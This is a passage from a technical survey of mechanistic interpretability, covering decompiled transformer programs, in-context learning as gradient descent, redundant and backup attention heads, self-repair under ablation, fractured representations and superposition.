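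The table also shows that training does not always produce the hand-built stages. Only one counting network in ten generalised. Decompiling and generalising also did not always occur together. Two of the interleaved-majority networks decompiled although none of the ten generalised, while three of the networks that copy strings without repeated pairs generalised but did not decompile.

For strings without repeated tokens, the recovered program is the two-step copying program from the section on hand-built circuits. When tokens can repeat but adjacent pairs cannot, the network has to match both the current token and the one before it. A single training run on these strings produced two different algorithms. After 3,300 steps, one attention head added a score for matching the current token to a score for matching the previous one, so positions that matched both scored highest. By the end of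 training, an MLP combined each token with the two before it into one variable, and the head matched on that variable. Both versions were at least 99.7% accurate at every length tested, so the change in algorithm could not be detected from accuracy.

### A program for sorting

The sorting network has one layer and one attention head. Its input is a list of different numbers followed by a separator, and it has to write the list out in order, one number at a time. The program is short:

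scores = select(tokens, tokens, A)

larger = aggregate(scores, tokens)

next = harden(larger)

prediction = softmax(next)

(This leaves out a line that copies `next` unchanged.) In the table A, scores are highest for keys slightly larger than the query and fall off as the key gets bigger. The head therefore collects the numbers above the current one, with most of the weight on the nearest. The `harden` step, which an MLP carries out, keeps the entry with the most weight and suppresses the rest. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the steps are:

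| Current token | What the head mostly collects | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | 4, the smallest number | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | A diffuse mixture, as nothing is larger | End marker |

A person could easily have thought of the rule, which is to keep writing the next larger number. But with the yes-or-no selection of the original RASP, they would select all the larger numbers equally and then find the smallest in another step. The trained head does both in one step by using graded scores. The program matches the network on 95% of inputs, or 90% after the last simplification.

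### Bracket programs that count differently

The formal languages included strings of brackets that open and close properly, with a limit on how deeply they nest. For a maximum depth of four, the trained network works by counting. Its attention head spreads attention evenly over everything so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start of the string. An MLP then applies three rules:

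- Another opening bracket may follow if the opening share minus the closing share is less than four times the start marker's share.
- A closing bracket may follow if the opening share is larger than the closing share.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

The start marker lets the network turn shares back into counts. An attention head can only average, so after "(()" it produces 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. There is exactly one marker, so at this length a share of 1/4 represents a count of one. The opening and closing shares also differ by 1/4, so one bracket is still open. After "((((" the marker's share is 1/5 and the difference is 4/5, four times as much, so the network rules out a fifth opening bracket.

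The networks for maximum depths of two and twelve follow the same plan less neatly. In the depth-two network, opening and closing brackets get unequal attention, so the shares are not proportional to the true counts. This need not cause errors, because if every opening bracket had, say, twice the weight of a closing one, the network could detect balance by comparing the opening share with twice the closing share. The depth-two program compensates for its uneven tally with extra terms that depend on the current token. The depth-twelve network has one even and one uneven tally, and the MLP's separate contributions for each correct each other. After a single opening bracket, for example, one contribution wrongly lowers the score for a second opening bracket and the other raises it again.

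Whether these count as the same algorithm depends on the level of detail, as Blass and colleagues would predict. All three networks tally the brackets and apply thresholds, and each program agrees with its network on at least 99% of inputs. But a researcher who defined the first stage as an exact count would find it in the depth-four network but not in the depth-two network.

### What a failed decompilation shows

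The depth-three network was perfect at every length tested, but the method failed to decompile it because its output changed too much when a constant replaced the divisor in layer normalisation. A short program for depth three certainly exists, since changing the four in the first rule above to a three produces one. The failure therefore comes from this particular network or from the method, not from the lack of a simple algorithm for the task.

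The method can fail because the network runs no short program, or because its program relies on layer normalisation or on an MLP that mixes its inputs in a way the method can't separate. Huang and colleagues regard the last two causes as uncommon, since layer normalisation was usually replaceable in the networks that generalised. But the method still failed on five of the fourteen formal-language networks that generalised.

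One of the five fits a theoretical prediction. Its language consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that contain at least one 0 and have only 2s after the last 0. Earlier work had shown that C-RASP, a related dialect, cannot express this language. The network still scored 100%, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the test strings may not have been hard enough to expose its errors.

They also checked whether networks that fail on long inputs might have a readable program for short ones. Six networks were nearly perfect up to length 50 and failed beyond it. When the program had to match only up to length 50, three of the six became decompilable. For the other three, replacing the divisor still destroyed almost all agreement, and the method gave no simple account of how they handled short inputs.

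### Why attention patterns can mislead

The bracket programs came from reading attention together with everything that used its output. Looking at attention alone gives a much worse picture. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* for a harder task with two types of bracket, where "([)]" is wrong even though the counts balance. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to know the type of the last bracket still open.

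The textbook method for matching brackets adds each opening bracket to the end of a list, called a stack, and removes it when its closing bracket arrives. The natural hand-built design has an attention head that attends directly to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had seen such patterns in trained networks. But when Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, nested at most four deep, most of the attention patterns looked nothing like this, although every network was at least 97% accurate.

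They also worked out what a network of this kind needs instead. Suppose the first layer gives each bracket a code for its type and depth. Let u be the vector that a bracket contributes to the second attention layer's output, before normalisation. To be right at every length, the network must have

u(opening bracket) + u(its closing partner) = 0

The proof adds matched pairs, such as "()", to a string without changing which bracket is still open. If each pair contributed even a small non-zero vector, a thousand pairs would contribute a thousand times as much and outweigh everything else. Normalisation would then shrink the total to a fixed size, leaving almost no trace of the open bracket that the network needs to identify. So the contributions of the two brackets in each pair must cancel.

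Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention, which weights every position equally, and the later layers can do the remaining computation. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate bracket strings of any length. When they trained networks with attention fixed this way, accuracy exceeded 99%.

In practice, attention patterns varied widely between trained networks. The researchers trained 40 networks from different starting weights and measured the squared difference between their attention patterns on one string. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer's output to a simple code for type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so fixing the first stage made the next one far more predictable.

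This doesn't contradict the decompiled programs. Uniform attention is the counting stage in the depth-four network, but it looks uninformative on a heatmap, and its role is visible only in what the MLP does with the result. The two studies also set different problems, since a network can handle one type of bracket by counting but must also track order when there are two.

The networks with two bracket types also did not learn an exact algorithm. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, their accuracy was well below perfect. It improved when Wen and colleagues penalized the networks during training for changing their predictions when extra matched pairs were added to the start of a string. So the hand-derived condition described what the networks needed, but ordinary training only brought them close to meeting it.

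### Comparing trained weights with hand-set ones

*Curve Circuits* (2021) compares trained and hand-set weights directly. Cammarata and colleagues studied units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at particular orientations. They worked out how the network builds these curve detectors from simpler detectors in earlier layers, then set the weights of new curve detectors by hand to follow the same plan. This was a good test of whether they had understood the learned weights. It is weaker evidence that training finds what a person would have invented, because they took the plan from the trained network.

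von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote a construction from theory and then checked whether training arrived at it. The subject was in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Each input contained ten pairs (x, y) from a random linear function and one further x, for which the network had to predict y. Every input used a new function, so the network could not memorise the answer.

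One way to solve such a problem is gradient descent, the method of small corrections that also trains neural networks. Start with a linear model ŷ = Wx and W = 0. One step with learning rate η on N examples changes W to

W = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

and the prediction for a new input x becomes

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The second formula has the form of an attention head. Each example has a key xᵢ and a value yᵢ, the new input is the query x, and the head adds up the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The formula lacks only the exponentiation that normally turns scores into shares, so the construction uses linear attention, which omits it. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η is 0.4. The match scores are 3 and 6, the sum is 2·3 + 4·6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6, the right answer for y = 2x. One step usually isn't enough to reach the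 right answer.

A single trained layer of linear attention behaved almost exactly like this construction. Von Oswald and colleagues compared the two on 10,000 new problems, checking both their predictions and how those predictions changed with the input. They also tried inputs from outside the training range, where both got worse in the same way. Since different algorithms could pass these tests, they compared the weights too. Many sets of weights implement the same construction, because multiplying one pair of matrices by a number and dividing another pair by it leaves the output unchanged, much like rescaling ReLU units. After they corrected for this, the trained weights closely matched the hand-set ones, and a network with weights halfway between the two did equally well.

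Trained networks with two or five layers outperformed the hand-built design, which runs one step of plain gradient descent per layer. They matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, replacing every x with (I − γXXᵀ)x, where the columns of X are the example inputs and γ is a tuned number. The two-layer network, which used the same weights in both layers, also passed the halfway test. For the five-layer network, the predictions still agreed but simple scaling no longer lined up the weights, so the evidence supports a shared algorithm but not a shared layout.

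The construction also needs each x and its y to be in the same token. When they were in separate tokens, a trained two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent, not two. Just before the network's performance jumped, its first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token. This suggests that the first layer was joining each x to its y and the second was doing the learning. A hand-built network would also need that extra stage. The researchers could train the two-layer network only after putting the exponentiation back into the first layer.

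It is much less certain whether large language models learn in context this way. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out that such constructions assume linear attention, linear regression and a special token format. Von Oswald and colleagues found a looser match with ordinary attention and layer normalisation, and only after small changes to the architecture. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) adds that the weights of real language models contain far fewer zeros than the hand-set matrices. It also reports that the weights of GPT-J, an open language model, kept changing throughout training instead of settling on the values the construction requires.

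Neither objection is decisive. Rotating the residual stream can turn a matrix with many zeros into one with none without changing the model's behaviour, so a lack of zeros may only mean a different layout. The measure of change in GPT-J is an average over all its weights, so a small circuit could stay fixed while other weights change. But these gaps in the objections don't establish the claim. The match is convincing for small networks trained on regression, but it remains a hypothesis for language models, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

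### A shortest-path circuit that shrinks during training

The closest fit between a textbook algorithm and trained weights comes from a network with much of the algorithm already built in. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, studied graph neural networks, which keep some numbers for every node of a graph and update them from the node's neighbours. The task was to find the shortest distance from a source node to the others. The Bellman-Ford algorithm does this by repeating one update at every node v:

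d(v) ← min over neighbours u of [d(u) + w(u, v)]

Here d is the best distance found so far and w is the length of the connection. Each of the network's two layers was designed to take a minimum over neighbours, so training only had to find the expression inside the brackets. The training set was a few carefully chosen graphs with up to six nodes, and an L1 penalty on the size of the weights pushed unneeded ones towards zero. An earlier proof had shown that a network trained like this must learn Bellman-Ford. These conditions are more favourable than those of ordinary training.

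He and colleagues estimated how much each connection affected the output and built a circuit from the most important ones. The circuit needed only ten of the network's 18,240 connections, the minimum that theory predicted. On test graphs of up to 200 nodes, the circuit alone had an error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing those ten connections from the network raised its error to about 21,871. Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, had circuits that computed the same function with different neurons.

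In another version, the built-in minimum did not include the node's own current distance, so the network had to learn that comparison itself. It found a formula that a person might well have used:

min(a, b) = a − relu(a − b)

If a is 7 and b is 5, this gives 7 − 2 = 5, and if a is 5 and b is 7, it gives 5 − 0 = 5. The learned version is slightly off because the network multiplies a by 0.5905 and b by 0.6102 inside the ReLU, where a person would use the same number for both. As a result, the correction starts only when a is about 3% larger than b. The layout is also less obvious than the formula, because one neuron carries a, another carries the correction, and the next layer subtracts the correction from a.

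The same network design could also skip an algorithm. He and colleagues trained one network on shortest paths and on reachability, which asks whether a path from the source exists. The standard method for reachability is breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the source one step at a time. The network had no separate search stage, but its answers alone would not have revealed this, because it got every reachability question in the test set right. It multiplied its internal value for the shortest distance by −0.2927 and added 2.6463, so small distances counted as reachable and very large ones did not.

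Even in the shortest-path network, the ten-connection circuit appeared late in training. The full network was already accurate on large graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the smallest working circuit that He and colleagues extracted then had 73 connections. That number fell to 31 after 2,000 passes and to the final ten by 3,000, while the error barely changed. The early circuit needed its extra connections to work, so they were not remnants of some cruder method. After 1,000 passes, the final ten connections would have failed if tested alone, even though the full network could already find shortest paths.

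## One role split or spread across many units

Trained networks often spread a role over more parts than necessary, as the shortest-path network did early in its training. A researcher who looks for a counterpart to one hand-built unit may therefore find several, or none that seems to matter by itself. The results of ablation depend on how the network divides the role among its units.

### Copies, shares and joint codes

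Two units can hold redundant copies of a value, so either one is enough. They can each contribute part of it, and a later stage adds the parts. Or they can encode it jointly, so that the value depends on how their activations relate.

Suppose the two units have activations a and b, and the next stage should receive a value of 1. Removing a unit means setting its activation to zero.

| Layout | What the next stage computes | a, b | Intact | Without a | Without b | Without both |
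|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | a + b − relu(a + b − 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial contributions | a + b | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Joint code | 1 − relu(a − b) − relu(b − a) | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula for redundant copies caps the sum at 1, and the one for the joint code checks whether the two units agree. The layouts differ in their interaction, which is the drop in output from removing both units minus the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. The interaction is 1 for redundant copies, 0 for partial contributions and −2 for the joint code. Single ablations miss redundant copies. With the joint code, removing both units brings the output back to 1 because two zeros agree, even though the units no longer carry any information about the input. The test therefore needs more than one input. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0, the correct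 output is 0, and removing b has no effect.

The result also depends on what the researcher measures. In the split quadrant network, zeroing either copy of the relu(x) unit lowers the Q4 score at (0.5, −0.25) by 0.25, so each copy contributes part of the score. But the label doesn't change, so a researcher who recorded only labels would conclude that the copies were redundant.

### A logic gate with a divided input

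*Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (Elser and Lal, 2026) describes a split of this kind in trained networks. Every unit in these networks outputs +1 or −1, the sign of its weighted sum. A solver searches for weights that satisfy a set of constraints, without using gradient descent. Each unit's weighted sum must stay at least a certain distance (the margin) from zero, and the squares of the unit's weights must add up to its number of inputs. Together, these constraints favour units with few important weights. With the settings for logic circuits, a unit either copies one input or takes a majority vote of three. A vote with one input held constant works as an AND or an OR.

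The training data came from random five-layer circuits of such gates, working on 32 bits. With a constant input added, each unit had 33 inputs, so a copying unit should have one weight of size √33 (about 5.7), and a voting unit should have three weights of size √11 (about 3.3). The first-layer weights were close to these values, but the weights across all five layers varied much more.

Elser and Lal explain the variety by noting that a layer sometimes contains two units that always agree, because both copy the same earlier unit. A later gate can then use either one, or divide its weight w between them as pw and (1 − p)w. Suppose a vote with weights 3.32, 3.32 and 3.32 divides the last one evenly. The squares of the weights now add up to 27.5 instead of 33, so the solver scales all the weights up to 3.63, 3.63, 1.82 and 1.82, which brings the sum back to 33. The gate now has four relevant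 inputs instead of three, but it still gives the right output for every combination of inputs that occurs, and its margin has grown from 3.32 to 3.63.

Zeroing one of the two smaller inputs would not change the gate's output either, since a weight of 1.82 can break a tie between the other two votes. Zeroing both would leave those ties unresolved. A person building the circuit would pick one of the two sources, but nothing in the data favours one over the other. Elser and Lal consider such splits inevitable when the values in higher layers become less varied.

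### Hand-built, trained and random quadrant networks

Bleher studied how roles are divided using quadrant classifiers of two shapes, one with four units in the first hidden layer and one with three. Both have four units in the second hidden layer. The hand-built four-unit network has one detector for each sign. The hand-built three-unit network has to mix the coordinates, using relu(x + y), relu(−x + y) and relu(−x − y), and labels only 86.6% of the test points correctly. Bleher also trained one network of each shape, with accuracies of 99.7% and 99.9%. Three more of each shape were given random weights and performed at chance.

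Instead of zeroing a group of units directly, Bleher moves the input until all of them reach zero. At each step, the method chooses the smallest movement that lowers every active unit in the group at the same rate. If m units are still active and the matrix J describes how their activations respond to the input, the movement v solves

Jv = −(1, …, 1)/√m

or comes as close as possible if there is no exact solution. At the point (1, 2), for example, the hand-built detector for positive x has activation 1 and the second-layer unit for Q1 has activation 3. Suppressing the detector moves the point straight left to (0, 2), and the Q1 unit falls to 2.

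If suppressing a group of units reliably changes another unit, Bleher records a directed simplex, which is an ordered list of the group followed by the affected unit. The test uses 128 inputs from one quadrant, and the change must exceed a small margin. A simplex's dimension is one less than its number of units, so a list of two units, called an edge, has dimension one. A longer list counts as a simplex only if all the shorter lists inside it do too. Bleher also records how much of the group's activation had to be removed before the effect became lasting. The simplices for one set of inputs form a complex.

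These links show which activations change together, which doesn't always match how the units are connected. In the hand-built four-unit network, the method finds an edge from the Q1 unit back to the detector for positive x, although no connection runs that way. It does so because the only way to switch off the Q1 unit is to move the input, which also lowers the detector's activation. The method also misses the central step of the design, in which the Q1 unit combines the detectors for positive x and positive y. Moving the input left doesn't change y, so neither detector affects the other. Without an edge between them, the method never tests them as a pair.

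The table gives the number of simplices in each complex, counting single units as simplices of dimension zero:

| First-layer units | Quadrant | Hand-built | Trained | Three random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Q1 | 22 | 24 | 48, 100, 10 |
| 4 | Q2 | 22 | 220 | 370, 419, 8 |
| 4 | Q3 | 22 | 132 | 62, 38, 20 |
| 4 | Q4 | 22 | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |
| 3 | Q1 | 13 | 365 | 15, 10, 11 |
| 3 | Q2 | 17 | 346 | 327, 10, 11 |
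| 3 | Q3 | 13 | 87 | 30, 10, 7 |
| 3 | Q4 | 23 | 32 | 19, 23, 19 |

The hand-built complexes have at most 23 simplices and never go above dimension two. The trained ones have up to 365, and four of the eight reach dimension four. Comparison with random networks does not support the conclusion that training spreads each role over larger groups of units. With four first-layer units, five of the twelve random complexes are larger than the trained complex for the same quadrant, and three of the 24 random complexes reach dimension four. Bleher therefore concludes that neither size nor dimension shows that a complex reflects learned structure. With three first-layer units, the trained complexes are always the largest, but one trained network and three random ones are too few to establish a difference.

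The random networks probably have large complexes because every unit depends on the same two coordinates. Suppressing a unit that mixes x and y will usually shift many of the others, whether its weights are trained or random. The counts also depend on the correction for running many tests. For Q3 in the trained three-unit network, the complex has 80 simplices besides the single units, but it would have 220 without the correction. The same group of units can also be counted several times, in different orders.

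A high-dimensional simplex does not show that its units form a joint code. Bleher points out that the test checks only whether suppressing the group has an effect, without comparing it to the effects of suppressing each member separately. Partial contributions and redundant copies can therefore look the same. Changing the input cannot silence one of two exact copies without silencing the other, so to detect redundancy, a researcher has to remove one copy and leave the other running.

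### Backup heads in a language model

The best-known case of redundancy in a language model comes from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Researchers measure performance by comparing logits, the raw scores the model gives possible next tokens.

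In the intact model, the logit for "Mary" is on average 2.57 higher than the logit for "John" across such sentences. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name movers reduces this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, a positive interaction like that of the redundant copies.

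A researcher who tests heads one at a time may overlook both groups, because the backups compensate for a missing name mover, and a missing backup makes little difference while the name movers are working. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on every measurement of single heads in the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head both with and without the name movers present, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are gone. For the redundant copies in the first table, removing b has an effect of 0 while a is present and 1 when a is gone, so the effect grows by 1, whereas the effect of removing an irrelevant unit would stay at 0.

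This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on which heads the researchers removed. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell from 94% to 40%, below chance.

### Why removing a component can have little effect

A name mover contributes in the intact model by writing the name into the residual stream. Ablation doesn't measure that contribution by itself, because everything downstream also responds to the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the term self-repair for the difference:

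self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single heads with outputs from unrelated text. They found self-repair in several families of language models, on general text as well as special tasks. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

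Some of this repair needs no backup component. Removing a head tends to make the residual stream smaller, so layer normalisation divides it by a smaller number and scales up everything left in it. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the removed head contributed 0.5 of that. The logit falls to 14.5, but scaling it up by 2% raises it to 14.79. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of the repair.

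Some self-repair also comes from components that normally lower the score of the token the model predicts. When the signal they respond to disappears, they lower it less, so the correct token regains some of its score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated to two such heads. It also reports other heads that had no large negative effect in the intact model but began to help after the ablation.

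Perhaps those heads were never dormant either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components behave by the same rule before and after an ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of the verdict. Then they varied the signal in these neurons by degrees. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Between 1 and −1, a downstream component's contribution to the correct verdict roughly follows a straight line:

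E(λ) = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants for that component. If c is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is gone. It seems to switch from hindering to helping, but its rule hasn't changed. With c = 1 and γ = −1, the contribution rises from 0 to 1, and the component would pass for a dormant backup. A straight-line response is therefore compatible with the results of Gong and colleagues.

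Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 worked against the signal. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed such a line, and all seven worked against the signal. This is good evidence that much apparent backup is a standing response, but it doesn't show that all of it is, since the other three heads did not fit. The true-or-false experiments also covered only one task and one output token, and the researchers had selected directions whose effects on the vocabulary related to truth.

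*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also suggests that the known suppressing heads account for only part of the repair. In the larger GPT-2 XL, removing the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32 logits, changes in other components contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed the rest. The 0.51 logits may include unidentified standing responses.

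A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a trained component lacks a role found in the hand-built circuit. A better test is to remove the component and prevent its possible backups from responding. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backup heads they had found at their normal outputs, the model's lead dropped sharply.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

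Backup heads can do the same job on the same inputs. A network can also divide a job by input, so that one set of units applies a rule to some inputs and another set applies the same rule to others. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues argue that conventional training tends to produce this division, which they call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because disconnected parts of the network handle a single regularity, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

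Kumar and colleagues' main example is a pair of networks that draw a symmetric skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, then used gradient descent to train a new network of the same architecture to draw the same skull.

The input is a pixel's position, so each hidden unit's activations across all positions also form a picture. In the bred network, these pictures become symmetric in the early layers and stay symmetric, and different units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't seem to match until the output layer. Changing one weight in the bred network opened and closed the mouth while leaving the rest of the skull intact, but changing single weights in the trained network distorted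 the skull in meaningless ways.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network has orderly features along directions that don't line up with single units. They looked at the principal components of the activations, which are the directions of greatest variation, and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered. This makes it unlikely that its features are orderly but simply rotated away from the single units, although that judgment depends largely on how the pictures look to a person.

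### Does a fractured representation do any harm?

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to hurt generalisation most where training data is sparse, because a network that learned a principle in separate pieces may fail to apply it to a new case. They also expect it to limit creativity and make further learning harder. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Such errors are weak evidence of fracture, since a single adding mechanism that is sensitive to wording could also produce them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's success is ambiguous too, because it may have a unified method or may just have seen more examples.

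The skull networks can't show a failure to generalise, because the picture already covers every possible input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as a case where two representations agree on observed outputs but disagree under intervention. On this view, any harm from fracture should appear when something changes the network, such as further training.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), two of Kumar's co-authors, tested this with hand-built networks in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They built the function y = |x| by hand as relu(x) + relu(−x), followed by a weight that sets the slope on both sides at once. They then trained this network further on positive x only, lowering the slope in small steps from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again. After twenty rounds, the hand-built network had forgotten much less than networks trained from scratch,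 as measured by the error for negative x.

Their explanation is that the hand-built network can change both sides together and then change them back. In a trained network, adjusting the positive side also disturbs the negative side, and the change back repairs only the side in the training data.

A unified layout helps when the new task follows the layout's own regularities, but it gives no general protection against forgetting. When the new target was a sawtooth wave, the hand-built network forgot more than the trained ones, and a direct jump to the new slope also caused some forgetting. Trained networks forgot much less when the new target rescaled the whole function and the training points lay on both sides of zero. Any network of this type can rescale its output by scaling its last weights.

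The skull networks followed the same pattern. The bred network kept the rest of the face intact through thirty rounds of opening and closing the mouth, while the trained network's picture gradually deteriorated. When the new target was a skull with an X painted on one side, both networks forgot. Lehman and Stanley also added extra units with almost no initial influence to the bred networks, and the more they added, the more the networks forgot. They suggest that training used these units to build new pathways that bypassed the original organisation.

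The cause of the fracture remains unclear. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) notes that the original comparison involved two changes at once, since the bred network evolved its wiring while the trained one had a fixed layout. When vision-language models did the breeding instead of people, the resulting skull network was less fractured than the trained one but had no neat controls for features such as the mouth. Kumar and colleagues themselves doubt that evolution is the main factor. In earlier work, networks that were evolved towards a fixed target picture were much more bloated than the Picbreeder originals, so the absence of a fixed goal may matter more.

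Gradient descent can also find better-organised solutions. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that it does so for Picbreeder images when the network's depth and number of connections fall within a narrow range. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that learns to compress the main network's activations, and penalised the main network when they compressed poorly. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular hidden pictures. With the same penalty, a transformer learning division modulo 97, where the numbers wrap around after 96, reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. This fits the idea that fracture slows generalisation, but the penalty may have sped up learning for some other reason.

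## Several roles shared or compressed into the same units

One unit can take part in many roles through sharing or compression. In sharing, a component does a single job, and several computations use its result. In compression, a network represents more variables than it has dimensions, so each unit carries parts of several variables. This produces polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads can also be polysemantic.

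Hand-built circuits often use one unit for several functions. In the quadrant network, relu(x) contributes to the scores for both Q1 and Q4, and zeroing it can lower those two scores but no others. Chindemi and Grewe (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, want networks to keep this kind of reuse but object to what they call weight entanglement, where several functions depend on overlapping sets of weights and nobody can pick out or change the weights for just one of them. They compare it to an electric motor in which every part contributes to every job, so repairing one part would mean retuning the whole machine. Their test is to ablate the weights behind one function, which should impair whatever uses that function and leave everything else mostly intact. The relu(x) unit passes this test, but a unit in a compressed representation usually fails it for geometrical reasons.

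### Storing more features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Suppose feature i has strength xᵢ and its own direction wᵢ, a vector of length 1. The network stores all the features as one sum:

h = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ

A later component reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with wⱼ:

wⱼ·h = xⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ xᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ)

The first term is the correct value, and the rest is interference. Every other feature adds its own strength multiplied by its overlap with feature j (the dot product of their directions). Tracr avoids interference by giving its variables perpendicular directions, whose overlap is zero. But a space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than d features must let some of them overlap, which is called superposition.

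Superposition is tolerable if the overlaps are small and few features are active at once, so it suits sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.036 in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If twenty other features are active at strength 1 and the overlaps have random signs, the interference is typically about √20 × 0.036 = 0.16. With 500 active features it would be about 0.8, nearly as large as the signal.

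### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions at 120 degrees to one another fit in a plane:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Every pair has an overlap of −0.5. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, describe a toy model from 2022 that stores features in this way and then recovers them:

output = relu(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying by W squeezes the features into the smaller space, multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot products, and b is a bias for each feature. With b = 0, the three-feature version gives these results:

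| Feature strengths | Stored vector | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it completely. When two are active, they weaken each other, and the weaker one can disappear. Three equally strong features cancel out and give the same result as no active features. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the three are active together on only 0.7% of inputs, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time.

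The bias can stay at zero here because no overlap is positive. If five features were spaced 72 degrees apart in the plane, neighbours would overlap by 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove that interference for a feature of strength 1, but would also lower the feature's own reading to 0.69. Larger weights could correct that reading for one strength, but not for every strength.

Neither coordinate represents only one feature. Zeroing the first erases feature 1 and also lowers the readings of the other two features from 1 to 0.75. Each feature still has a definite direction, but a researcher looking for a separate unit for each feature, as in a typical hand-built layout, would not find any.

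### Compressing a compiled transformer

Researchers can watch superposition form in compiled transformers because every variable starts in a known place. The main example in *Tracr* calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the inputs, and the other two hold `is_x`, which marks each x, and `frac_prevs`, the answer.

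Lindner and colleagues compressed the stream with a single matrix W. Whenever a component writes to the stream, W maps its output into fewer dimensions, and whenever a component reads from the stream, the transpose of W maps the contents back. They trained W to make the compressed model reproduce the original model's final output and the output of every layer, and kept all other weights frozen.

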